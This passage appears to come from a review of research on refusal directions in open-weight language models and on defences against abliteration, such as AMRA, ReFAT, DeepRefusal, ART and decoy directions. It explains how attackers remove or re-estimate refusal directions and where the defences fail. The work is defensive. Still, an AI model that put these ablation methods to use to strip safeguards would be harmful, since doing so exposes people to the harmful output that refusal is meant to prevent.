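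Removal gave less uniform results. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing a single category's direction stopped between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the model and category. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Some of the single-category figures are questionable. Removing the general safety direction from Gemma stopped only 1.8% of refusals, but Muhamed and colleagues got the same model to answer about two-thirds of harmful requests by removing one direction. Differences in the test prompts or in how the direction was chosen may explain the gap.

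The mixed direction helps an attacker, who doesn't need to find all 11 directions if one estimate from varied prompts covers most of them. Joad and colleagues offer an explanation based on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small set of features common to all kinds of refusal and a larger set that appeared only with particular topics or styles. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not whether they causally mediate it.

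*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions an intervention needs at once to control a behaviour reliably. Control should improve or hold steady as directions are added up to that number, then level off. This has to hold both for inducing the behaviour and for suppressing it, and incoherent replies count as failures.

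Wang and colleagues tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and adding more gave little improvement. Different directions could also serve this purpose. The researchers extracted directions in three ways, and all three worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama.

By contrast, removing five directions did not reliably stop refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Llama kept refusing, while Qwen often became incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry, but they also extracted its directions differently. They took the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, and the directions for instructed refusal from refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless prompts. Poorer estimates of the instructed-refusal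 directions could explain some of the difference. In any case, an attacker with the weights can leave such an instruction out.

### Concept cones

A steering dimensionality of one means that one direction is enough. It does not mean that only one direction will do. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone and build it from N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N. The cone contains every direction of the form

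r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Negative weights would let one vector work against another. Each direction in the cone has to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests it had refused while leaving its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues found these directions by optimising for the required effects instead of averaging activations. Removing a single optimised direction also did less damage to Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score fell from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with 52.8 when the difference in means was removed. A defence that equalises the means therefore blocks only one estimate of the refusal direction, which may not be the best one.

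They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, drawing 256 directions from each cone and measuring attack success after removing each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so five is not the number of refusal directions. More of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit levelled off at four, so five is not a sharp limit either. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

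### Testing for independence

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful prompts, removing either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

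cos(x, u) = cos(x with v removed, u)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Here x is the activation and cos is cosine similarity. The activation "with v removed" comes from a run in which v has also been absent from the earlier layers, so the comparison includes indirect effects. In practice, the search penalises departures from equality at the last token of harmful prompts, so its solutions are only approximately independent.

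Under this constraint, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Removing any one of them stopped refusal much more often than removing a random direction, though those found later had weaker effects. This could be because the model has few such directions, or only because each new constraint makes the search harder. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more gave a higher attack success rate than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no improvement.

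Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of multiple independent mechanisms. It is these studies' strongest evidence for that claim, but the single mechanism from the earlier example could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate unrelated to refusal, making it (2,0,100). Removing (1,1,0) leaves (1,−1,100), whose cosine similarity with (1,−1,0) is still about 0.014, so the two directions are almost independent at this layer by the definition. Removing both also has a larger effect than removing either, because the first coordinate falls to 0 instead of 1. But the model has only one mechanism, which depends on that coordinate.

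Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Tracing the directions to different parts of the network would be more convincing evidence of distinct mechanisms, as would finding requests whose refusal depends on one direction but not on another.

### Harm detection as an earlier step

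Two directions can also have different roles in one process, as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal. On harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction made the model answer that no harm was likely, while reversing the refusal direction did not change its answer.

The models' errors fit this account. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for refused harmful requests, but at the last token before the reply they were more like those for accepted harmless ones. Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A count of refusal directions could therefore include directions for several kinds of harm that all lead to the same refusal.

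In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identified features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were common to all the categories, and suppressing these reduced refusal more than suppressing the category-specific features did. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the common features as representing refusal and the category-specific ones as representing kinds of harm.

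Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features, each a hundred times larger, reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the model would begin its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", much more than suppressing the random sets did. This is causal evidence that harm features drive refusal features, so the two act in sequence rather than as separate routes to refusal. About half the refusal activity remained, either because the selected harm features were incomplete or because refusal has other inputs.

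The study does not show that nonlinear structure causes refusal. A sparse autoencoder uses a nonlinear function to compute how active each feature is, but each feature still contributes along a fixed direction. Yeo and colleagues also began with features that point roughly along the known refusal direction, so they could have missed a mechanism unrelated to that direction.

### Weak points and backups

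Most of the removal experiments are designed to find directions whose removal alone stops refusal. If refusal depends on the combined strength of two signals, removing either may stop it, so the search can find both. But if either signal is enough by itself, removing one has no visible effect, and the search may miss both. A larger cone therefore gives an attacker more directions to choose from, but it doesn't show that the model has backup signals that would preserve refusal.

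To find a backup refusal feature, researchers have to suppress one feature and see whether another takes over. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study refusal, and Joad and colleagues credit it with finding "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. So some redundancy may exist even in models without a defence designed to create it. Any redundancy in a model such as Qwen3-8B can't be very effective, because that model answered most harmful requests once Muhamed and colleagues had removed its refusal direction. A defence that relies on redundancy would have to train much stronger backups than Qwen3-8B has.

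## A test against one attack: replacing the refusal signal with random vectors

AMRA keeps a model's existing refusal mechanism instead of training the model to have backup routes to refusal. It changes how the layers pass the refusal signal along, so that the signal no longer lies in a direction that is easy to estimate. This edit requires no fine-tuning. Truong argues that earlier defences tried to strengthen refusal without making the refusal direction any harder to extract.

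### How the edit works

Writers are matrices that add their output to the residual stream. Each layer has two, one at the end of its attention step and one at the end of its feed-forward step. Readers are matrices that take their input from the stream. They include the matrices at the start of those same steps and the final matrix that turns the stream into scores for possible next words. AMRA changes the writers' output, then adjusts the readers to match.

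The developer first chooses which layers to edit. Truong computes a difference in means at each layer, removes it at that layer alone, and measures how many harmful requests the model then answers. The layers where removal has an effect are candidates for editing. This ruled out few layers, since the final settings covered every layer after the first nine in both models tested.

For each writer in those layers, the developer records its outputs at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, subtracts one set from the other, and applies PCA to the result. This gives perpendicular unit vectors, ranked by how much of the contrast they account for. Truong keeps the top one for Llama-3-8B and the top four for Gemma-2-9B. Let these vectors be the rows of a matrix R, and let A be a matrix of the same shape filled with random numbers that have mean zero and standard deviation ε. The writer W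 then becomes

W + (A − R)ᵀRW

The formula is easier to read with a single component r and a single random vector a, which Truong calls an alias. Where the old writer would have output y, the new one outputs

y − (r·y)r + (r·y)a

The first two terms are directional ablation. The last term puts the removed amount back, but along the alias.

Suppose r = (1,0) and a writer's outputs average (3,1) on harmful prompts and (1,1) on harmless ones. Replacing r with the alias (0.2, −0.1) changes the harmful average to (0,1) + 3(0.2, −0.1) = (0.6, 0.7) and the harmless average to (0,1) + (0.2, −0.1) = (0.2, 0.9). The difference in means changes from (2,0) to (0.4, −0.2), which is twice the alias.

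Later layers learned to respond to r, so they would miss the new signal. To correct this, the developer runs the model with and without the altered writers on the same prompts and compares the stream that enters each reader. From these pairs the developer fits a matrix M, which takes the altered stream x and estimates what one would have to add to get the original back. Each reader W becomes W + WM, so its output is

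W(x + Mx)

If x + Mx is close to the original stream, the reader produces nearly its original output. The rest of the computation, including the decision to refuse, should then go on as before.

The match is only approximate. M works with 8 directions of the altered stream in Llama and 16 in Gemma, out of several thousand. In the other directions, the readers are unchanged and the disturbance is not corrected. Truong also acknowledges that many ordinary activations have a small component along r, so the aliases add noise to computations unrelated to refusal.

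### What is left for an attacker to find

The worked example shows that AMRA does not make the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt equal. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a linear probe can therefore still get some information about the kind of prompt from the altered activations, so an attacker would not need a nonlinear probe to tell the two kinds apart.

The signal isn't faint either, because a typical alias is longer than the unit vector it replaces. Truong describes the aliases as low-variance, and the chosen ε of 0.025 keeps each coordinate small. But an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the typical length of an alias is 0.025 × √4,096 = 1.6.

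The protection must then come from the signal's direction. If each writer has its own alias, the stream carries the sum of all the aliases written so far, and this sum changes direction from layer to layer. Suppose one writer's alias is (1,0) and a later writer's is (0,1). After the second writer, the signal lies along (1,1), and an attacker who estimates and removes that direction erases the signal there. But between the two writers the signal is (1,0), and removing the same direction leaves (0.5, −0.5). A reader at that point still receives half of the original signal along (1,0).

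Truong doesn't offer this explanation, and the experiments don't test it. It would explain why the defence weakens a single-direction attack without stopping it, which is roughly what the results show.

### The original test

Truong attacked each defended model with one method, directional ablation along a difference in means. Truong recomputed this direction on each defended model, which is a much more demanding test than reusing the direction from the undefended model. When Muhamed and colleagues tested a defence that rotates the refusal direction, the attack success rate was 68% once the attacker recomputed the difference in means on the rotated model.

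The table gives the main results, along with those for AlphaSteer, a method that steers activations towards refusal. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Defence | Refusal score before attack | Refusal score after attack | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% | 74.1% |
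| Gemma-2-9B | AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 5.63 | 0.88 | 16.8% | 66.1% |

Truong never defines the refusal score, so its scale is unclear, though a higher value means that the model retains more refusal. It cannot be the score that Arditi and colleagues use, which is 1 if a reply contains a stock refusal phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The range would fit a log-odds score, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. If that guess is right, a score of 5.69 corresponds to a 99.7% chance of refusal and −1.31 to about 21%. Truong treats zero as a meaningful boundary and takes the negative score on Gemma as a sign that the attack still partly succeeded.

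By that standard the Llama result is hard to interpret, because the undefended model also had a clearly positive score after the attack. The attack may not have removed its refusal, in which case AMRA's gain of 2.16 points was measured against a model that may still have been refusing most requests. Arditi and colleagues had much more success with directional ablation on Llama-3 8B, which then wrote a defamatory article about a president that it had previously declined to write. It is also uncertain which Llama was tested for AMRA. Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a version of the work listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the method APRA and reports the same gains on both models, but names Llama-3.1-8B.

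Gemma is a better test, since the attack clearly worked on the undefended model. Its refusal score fell by 23.1 points without a defence and by 8.5 with AMRA, so the defence prevented nearly two-thirds of the drop. But AMRA also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a maths test, by 22.6 percentage points and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The number of bits it needed per byte of the Pile, a large text collection, rose by 18%. Truong attributes the damage to replacing four components per writer instead of one. AlphaSteer ended with a higher refusal score than AMRA but did even more damage to the model's maths.

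The other comparisons are weaker evidence of AMRA's merits. Surgical, one of the rival methods, is meant to reduce false refusals, so its poor performance is unsurprising. Circuit Breakers is a safety defence, but its developers hadn't designed it for this attack, and its scores afterwards were almost the same as those of the undefended models (5.54 on Llama and −16.02 on Gemma).

Truong doesn't seem to report how many harmful requests the attacked models answered. The paper gives attack success rates on HarmBench, but they seem to describe the models before the attack, because the rate for undefended Gemma is 2%. Muhamed and colleagues found that the same model answered about two-thirds of harmful requests after its refusal signal was removed. So the evidence that AMRA preserves refusal rests on the undefined score alone, and the test didn't measure whether the attacked models still wrote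 sensible replies.

The main limitation Truong states is that the paper tested only one attack, which leaves open whether nonlinear probes or iterative searches could get past the aliases. Truong adds that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to locate but does not strengthen refusal itself.

### The retest by a rival group

Brugere and colleagues later compared AMRA with INSEP, their own defence, which trains harmful and harmless activations to overlap. They used five attacks. Three edit the weights using estimated directions, one searches for edits automatically, and one supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Truong had released no code, so Brugere's team rebuilt AMRA from the paper, which leaves some choices open. For example, AMRA subtracts a mean from the harmful and harmless outputs before comparing them, but the paper doesn't specify whether both sets share that mean.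 If each set has its own, the subtraction removes the difference in means before PCA begins. A reimplementation could therefore differ materially from the original.

With the defence, harm on Qwen2.5-7B stayed low under all five attacks, between 0.04 and 0.12. Without it, harm reached 0.85 under the automated search. But only 54% of the defended model's replies were coherent, and 53% answered the question. When an AMRA-defended OLMo-2-1B was asked how to make a realistic replica of a document for a prank, its reply began with a promise of a document and continued with variations on the heading "Document Number 001".

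The composite score, which multiplies safety by the weakest behavioural measure and by the share of MMLU accuracy retained, penalises such replies. For AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.063, the weakest behaviour was directness at 0.527, and MMLU fell from 78.2% to 66.3%, so 85% of it remained:

(1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.85 ≈ 0.42

For the undefended model, average harm was 0.504, the weakest behaviour was 0.949 (it declined about 5% of harmless prompts), and there was no loss on MMLU:

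(1 − 0.504) × 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.47

By this measure, applying AMRA was slightly worse than doing nothing.

AMRA's mean composite across models was 0.378, and the undefended mean was 0.469. These averages cover different models, because the reimplementation could not edit Phi-4, which merges matrices that AMRA has to change separately. On the seven models that both cover, the undefended mean is 0.448. The individual results, which are more informative than either average, follow in order of directness (the share of replies that answer the question).

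| Model | Directness with AMRA | Harm, difference in means | Harm, automated edit search | Composite with AMRA | Composite undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 0.425 | 0.730 | 0.421 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97% | 0.296 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.376 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66% | 0.093 | 0.178 | 0.567 | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.419 | 0.470 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50% | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.369 | 0.512 |
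| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.230 | 0.527 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.660 |

Harm under the automated search falls in exactly the same order as directness. The search got harmful answers wherever AMRA left the model working, and when harm was close to zero, at least half of the replies no longer answered the question. Some of this may be because a larger disturbance hides the signal better, but a simpler explanation is that a broken model can't write useful text, harmful or otherwise.

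The automated search was the most harmful attack on average, at 0.215, but it achieved almost nothing on four models and mostly succeeded on the other two, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Without a defence, the search reached 0.893 on Mistral-7B and 0.832 on Llama-3.2-1B, so AMRA reduced harm by roughly a fifth on the first and a third on the second. Against the plain difference in means, the kind of attack that Truong had tested, AMRA reduced harm by about a third to two-fifths. AMRA seems to give a working model partial protection, and less against a search than against a single estimate.

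The comparison with no defence also depends on how one combines the attacks. A composite that uses the most harmful attack on each model, instead of the average, is closer to the threat and favours AMRA, which scores 0.326 against 0.174 for the undefended models on the same seven.

### Could better settings rescue it?

A defender of AMRA could argue that the retest used poor settings. Truong chose the settings for each model with an automated search that tried to limit the loss of both refusal under attack and utility. Brugere and colleagues used fixed defaults for their main comparison. For most models, these defaults replaced two components per writer, whereas Truong had chosen one for Llama. For Gemma-2-2B, which had the worst results in the retest, they replaced four, the number Truong had chosen for the much larger Gemma-2-9B and had blamed for that model's losses.

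Chance also plays a large part. The aliases are random, and on Qwen2.5-7B the composite averaged 0.416 over three training seeds with a standard error of 0.197, the largest for any defence on that model. Some versions must therefore have been far better than others. A developer could legitimately generate many versions before release, test them and publish the best.

Brugere and colleagues tried something close to this. They ran 100 trials of each of five defences, including AMRA, on Qwen2.5-7B to find better settings. AMRA improved the most, and its best version had a composite of 0.743, compared with 0.503 for the undefended model in that experiment. That version's harm score was 0.025 or less under every attack, including the automated edit search. The tuning used harm scores from only two of the five attacks, neither of which was the automated edit search, so the low harm under that attack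 is not simply a result of tuning against it.

This version also does not fit the pattern in the table. About 83% of its replies answered the question, and 88% were coherent. If damage alone explained the low harm, a model working this well should have given many more harmful answers, unless the attacks damaged its text further. The settings search is therefore the best evidence so far that aliases can protect a model that mostly works.

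The tuned model still had substantial losses. It declined 16.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the undefended model, and its MMLU accuracy was 70.8% instead of 78.6%. INSEP had a higher composite score, 0.864, with its default settings and no search. The tuned AMRA score is also probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 100 trials at a single seed, and the settings were chosen partly on measures that count towards the composite. The same caution applies to Truong's figures. That search used MMLU and text prediction as its named measures of utility, but on Gemma, GSM8K fell furthest, and it was not one of those measures.

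Brugere and colleagues ran their settings search on only one model, so there is no evidence yet on whether tuning would rescue Gemma-2-2B or the OLMo models. They tested AMRA against an automated search, one of the two kinds of attack that Truong had left open. They applied the other kind, nonlinear probes, to INSEP but not to AMRA, so that gap remains.

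## Tests of defences that train refusal to survive removal

A developer can leave the refusal signal easy to find and train the model to refuse without it. An attacker who estimates and removes the signal should gain little, because another part of the computation still produces a refusal. Undefended models seem to have only weak backups, so the training has to create stronger ones.

### Training with the signal removed

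Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method known as ReFAT. It fine-tunes the model to give refusals to harmful requests, but on some of those requests, chosen at random, it removes the difference in means from the activations at every layer. If p is the probability of removal, the average loss on harmful requests is

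p × (loss with the direction removed) + (1 − p) × (loss with the activations intact)

where the loss is lower when the model gives the refusal a higher probability. A separate term trains the model to answer harmless requests, with nothing removed. After training, the model runs normally.

The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from small random samples of prompts. This makes it harder to lower the training loss by moving the refusal signal to a new direction, because the next estimate will probably capture that direction.

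Yu and colleagues also wanted to protect against jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past refusal. They found that successful jailbreak prompts push activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual amount of that direction made the jailbreaks largely ineffective. Removing the direction during training can therefore substitute for searching for such prompts, and it takes less computation.

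*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that computes one refusal direction on the original model and keeps it fixed. During fine-tuning, DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability one half and removes the direction from each token in the selected layers with probability one half, so it is missing from different places each time. DeepRefusal also trains the model on replies that have already begun harmfully, so that the model learns to refuse partway through.

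Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At each training step, ART copies the model and removes a refusal direction from the copy at the layer where this does the most damage. It then updates the original weights in the way that would make harmful replies less likely in the copy.

Unlike ReFAT and DeepRefusal, ART does not train models on refusals of harmful requests, because Kuo and colleagues found that training on them made models decline more harmless requests. ART discourages harmful text without teaching the model what to write instead.

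### Changing the refusals or the harmful states

Extended-refusal training teaches a model to give longer refusals and doesn't simulate an attack. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models word their refusals briefly and uniformly, which concentrates the signal in one direction. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write longer replies to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains why. They fine-tuned models on these replies together with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

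These longer replies may also avoid a limit on hiding refusal. If a model's refusals and answers begin with different words, its last layer must contain a linearly readable difference between them before it writes the first word. An extended refusal can begin much as an answer would, so this difference might not have to appear until the model has written several sentences. Abu Shairah and colleagues give a different explanation, arguing that the longer replies spread the signal over more dimensions.

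Circuit Breakers is one of two other methods that change how the model represents harmful content. It trains the model to alter its usual internal states for harmful text, so that it can't continue a harmful reply even if it has failed to refuse. Xie and colleagues object that the trained model tends to produce gibberish where a user needs a clear refusal.

RepBend (2025) also fine-tunes the model, pushing its internal states for unsafe text away from those of the original model while keeping its states for safe text close to the original ones.

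### Results in the original tests

The table gives attack success rates after directional ablation, taken from each method's own paper. For extended refusal, the figures are 100% minus the reported refusal rate.

| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT | Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT | Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
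| DeepRefusal | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| ART | Gemma-3-1B | 93% | 49% |
| ART | Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 65% |
| Extended refusal | Llama-2-7B | 79.3% | 7.3% |
| Extended refusal | Qwen2.5-3B | 84.9% | 9.1% |
| Extended refusal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.4% | 3.3% |

All the defences helped, but the results in the table aren't comparable enough to rank them. Undefended Llama-3-8B answered 53.3% of harmful prompts in one paper and 92.5% in another, so the tests differ in prompts, judges or the strength of the attack. ART's test was especially strict, because Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if any one of many variants of the edit produced a harmful reply.

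ReFAT has the most useful control, in which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the models on the same refusals without simulating the removal of refusal. This lowered attack success only from 53.3% to 50.8% on Llama and from 85.6% to 70.0% on Mistral, so most of ReFAT's benefit on those two models came from the simulated removal. But on Gemma, the ordinary training lowered attack success from 92.8% to 44.2%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. MMLU scores, which measure general ability, stayed within one point of the originals after ReFAT.

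With the refusal direction removed, the ReFAT-trained Llama sometimes began in a jaunty tone ("The not-so-simple question!") and then declined. Removing the direction still disrupted the standard opening, which suggests that something else produced the refusal.

Attacks succeeded least often against DeepRefusal, but it had worse side effects. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU barely changed, while the conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, the lowest of any defence that Xie and colleagues tested on that model. The defended model also refused about 29% of a set of harmless prompts likely to cause false refusals. Removing the direction everywhere during training, instead of at random places, raised the refusal rate on these prompts to 49.5%.

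Extended-refusal models still refused more than 90% of harmful prompts after ablation, compared with 13 to 21% for the original models. But the judge only labelled replies safe or unsafe, so harmless gibberish could count as a refusal. Ablation left about 11% of the defended Llama-2's replies incoherent. Even if all of these counted as refusals, about 82% of its replies would have been both coherent and safe, well above the original model's 21%. The result on Qwen2.5-3B is easier to interpret, because 98.7% of its replies stayed coherent and its MMLU score hardly changed.

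It is less certain that the length of the refusals made the difference, because Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on short refusals of the same prompts. Extra refusal training alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since in experiments by Xie and colleagues it lowered attack success on Llama-2 only from 90.4% to 73.3%.

ART allowed more harmful behaviour than the other defences. On Gemma-3-1B, the defended model gave no harmful answers before the attack and answered about half the harmful prompts after it. It also refused 11% of harmless prompts, up from none.

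### Protection against other kinds of tampering

Kuo and colleagues developed ART after finding that simpler attacks worked against two defences built to resist harmful fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from mostly under 10% to between 16% and about 97%. The training used in those defences does not constrain how the model behaves once a refusal direction is removed, and the model keeps whatever harmful knowledge it learned earlier.

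Conversely, ART alone did not protect Llama-3.1-8B against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded on 76.8% of prompts with ART and 76.6% without it. Adding ART to TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, lowered that figure to 43.0% and the success rate of ablation from 99% to 67%, which still left the model far from safe.

### What one re-estimated direction can show

If removing a single direction makes a defended model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, the defence has failed against anyone who can find that direction. The result is harder to interpret when the model still refuses, and it matters which model the direction came from.

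Suppose a model's activations are (2,0) on harmful prompts and (0,0) on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 1.5. Training with the direction (1,0) removed might produce a model that has activations of (2,2) on harmful prompts and refuses when either coordinate exceeds 1.5. Removing the old direction leaves (0,2), so it still refuses. But its difference in means is now (2,2). Removing that direction leaves (0,0), so the model answers the harmful prompts.

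DeepRefusal on Llama-2 fits this pattern. Removing the refusal direction computed on the original model gave an attack success rate of 0.0%, compared with 36.9% when the direction was recomputed on the defended model. The gap was wider on Llama-3-8B when Xie and colleagues lowered the probability of removal in training from 0.5 to 0.3. Attacks then succeeded on 11.1% of prompts with the original direction and 73.5% with the recomputed one. A developer who tested only the original direction would have greatly overestimated the protection.

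Recomputing the direction doesn't always produce the stronger attack. With Circuit Breakers on Llama-3-8B, attacks using the recomputed direction succeeded on 1.2% of prompts, compared with 48.0% for the original direction. The threat model assumes attackers don't have the undefended model, so they couldn't copy its direction. But the result shows that a defended model can still contain an effective direction that the difference in means fails to find.

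Refusal can also survive removal of the recomputed direction even when it depends on very few directions. Suppose half the harmful prompts produce activations of (4,0) and half produce (0,4), harmless prompts produce (0,0), and the model again refuses when either coordinate is above 1.5. The difference in means is (2,2). Removing its direction turns the harmful activations into (2,−2) and (−2,2). Each still has a coordinate above 1.5, so the model refuses every harmful prompt.

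The harmful and harmless means are now equal, so a second estimate on the same activations would find no difference between them, even though refusal depends on only two coordinates. A test with one re-estimated direction can show that removing the difference in means is not enough to stop refusal, but it can't show how much more an attacker would need.

### Whether protection is tied to the estimate used in training

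Brugere and colleagues argue that this kind of training protects only against the estimate of the refusal feature used in training. The model still separates harmful from harmless prompts, so an attacker can make a new estimate from other prompts, another layer or another token position.

DeepRefusal's weakness on Llama-2 supports the objection, as does a limitation of ReFAT that Yu and colleagues report. Their trained Llama was less cautious when a prompt led it to switch to another language or to slang. They attribute this to the narrow set of prompts used to estimate the refusal direction, and recommend using more varied prompts.

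Training a model against one refusal direction can also protect it against attacks that use others. DeepRefusal trained Llama-3-8B against only one fixed direction. Xie and colleagues then attacked the model with several directions constructed in different ways, including one perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier and two from the concept-cone work of Wollschläger and colleagues. Attacks with these three directions succeeded on 46.8 to 90.6% of prompts on the undefended model, but on no more than 1.3% on the defended model.

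This is good evidence that protection can extend beyond the training estimate, but it covers only one model, on which the recomputed difference in means had already failed. Xie and colleagues did not report the same test on Llama-2, where it would have been more revealing. They also do not say whether they computed the three alternative directions on the original model or the defended one, which can make a large difference.

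Evidence conflicts on whether recomputing the direction during training answers the objection. When Xie and colleagues tried this in a variant of DeepRefusal, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. They found the recomputed directions unstable.

However, the variant may have had a more general problem. It also complied with 76.2% of harmful requests when the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, compared with 3.0% for a version trained without any removal. The result is therefore weak evidence against ReFAT, which Xie and colleagues did not test directly.

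Extended-refusal training uses no estimate, so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same form. Brugere and colleagues instead point out that its developers tested the method only against the usual difference in means.

Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations before and after ablation. It fell from 76 to 47 in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 75 to 65 in the extended-refusal version. They take the larger remaining distance as the reason refusal survives. But a linear attacker also measures the difference between these averages, so it is reasonable to worry that a new estimate would find another direction to remove. That direction might track harmfulness instead of refusal, in which case removing it would achieve little.

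*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the training to more than one direction. The developer disables all the refusal directions identified so far and trains the model to refuse without them. The developer can repeat this after finding new directions, but the training covers only those already found, and an attacker may find others.

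## Tests against repeated search: misleading the attacker's estimate

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a large decoy signal to distort the attacker's estimate of it. Muhamed and colleagues create the decoy by editing a few neurons and set it at right angles to the refusal signal. An attacker who removes the difference in means should then delete the decoy and leave refusal working.

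Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO against a single estimate, an automated edit search, and an attacker who re-estimates for up to eight rounds. They say nobody had tested the earlier trained defences against the last two.

### How the decoy works

Each layer's feed-forward step contains thousands of neurons. In the models tested, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the current activation, passes one through a smooth gate, multiplies the two results and writes the product into the residual stream along a direction of its own. DDO makes both sums read the same number, the activation's component a along the refusal direction. The neuron then writes

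s × βa²σ(βa) × u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to the refusal direction, β and s are constants that the developer tunes, and σ is the logistic function, which is near 0 for large negative inputs and near 1 for large positive ones.

With β = 1.3, the value chosen for Llama-3-8B, the middle factor is about 20.7 when a is 4, 1.0 when a is 1, and 0.1 when a is −4. A prompt with a refusal component of 4 therefore gets about twenty times as much of the decoy as a prompt with a component of 1.

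The developer edits neurons whose outputs are already small, so that the model loses little. The main version changes one neuron per layer in layers 6 to 14 of Llama-3-8B. A decoy inside the layers that produce refusal can damage refusal itself. On Qwen3-8B, decoys in those layers cut the refusal rate before any attack from 37% to 19%, while decoys placed earlier left it at 35%. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time with decoys in the refusal layers and 35% of the time with the earlier decoys.

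### Why linear disguises fail

A simpler decoy would be proportional to a. Suppose a is 4 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless one, and the decoy is five times as large as the refusal component. With the refusal component as the first coordinate and the decoy as the second, the activations are (4,20) and (1,5), and their difference is (3,15). All three vectors lie along the same line, so removing the attacker's direction leaves (0,0) for both prompts. The decoy changes the direction that the attacker must remove, but the attacker's new estimate matches that direction exactly.

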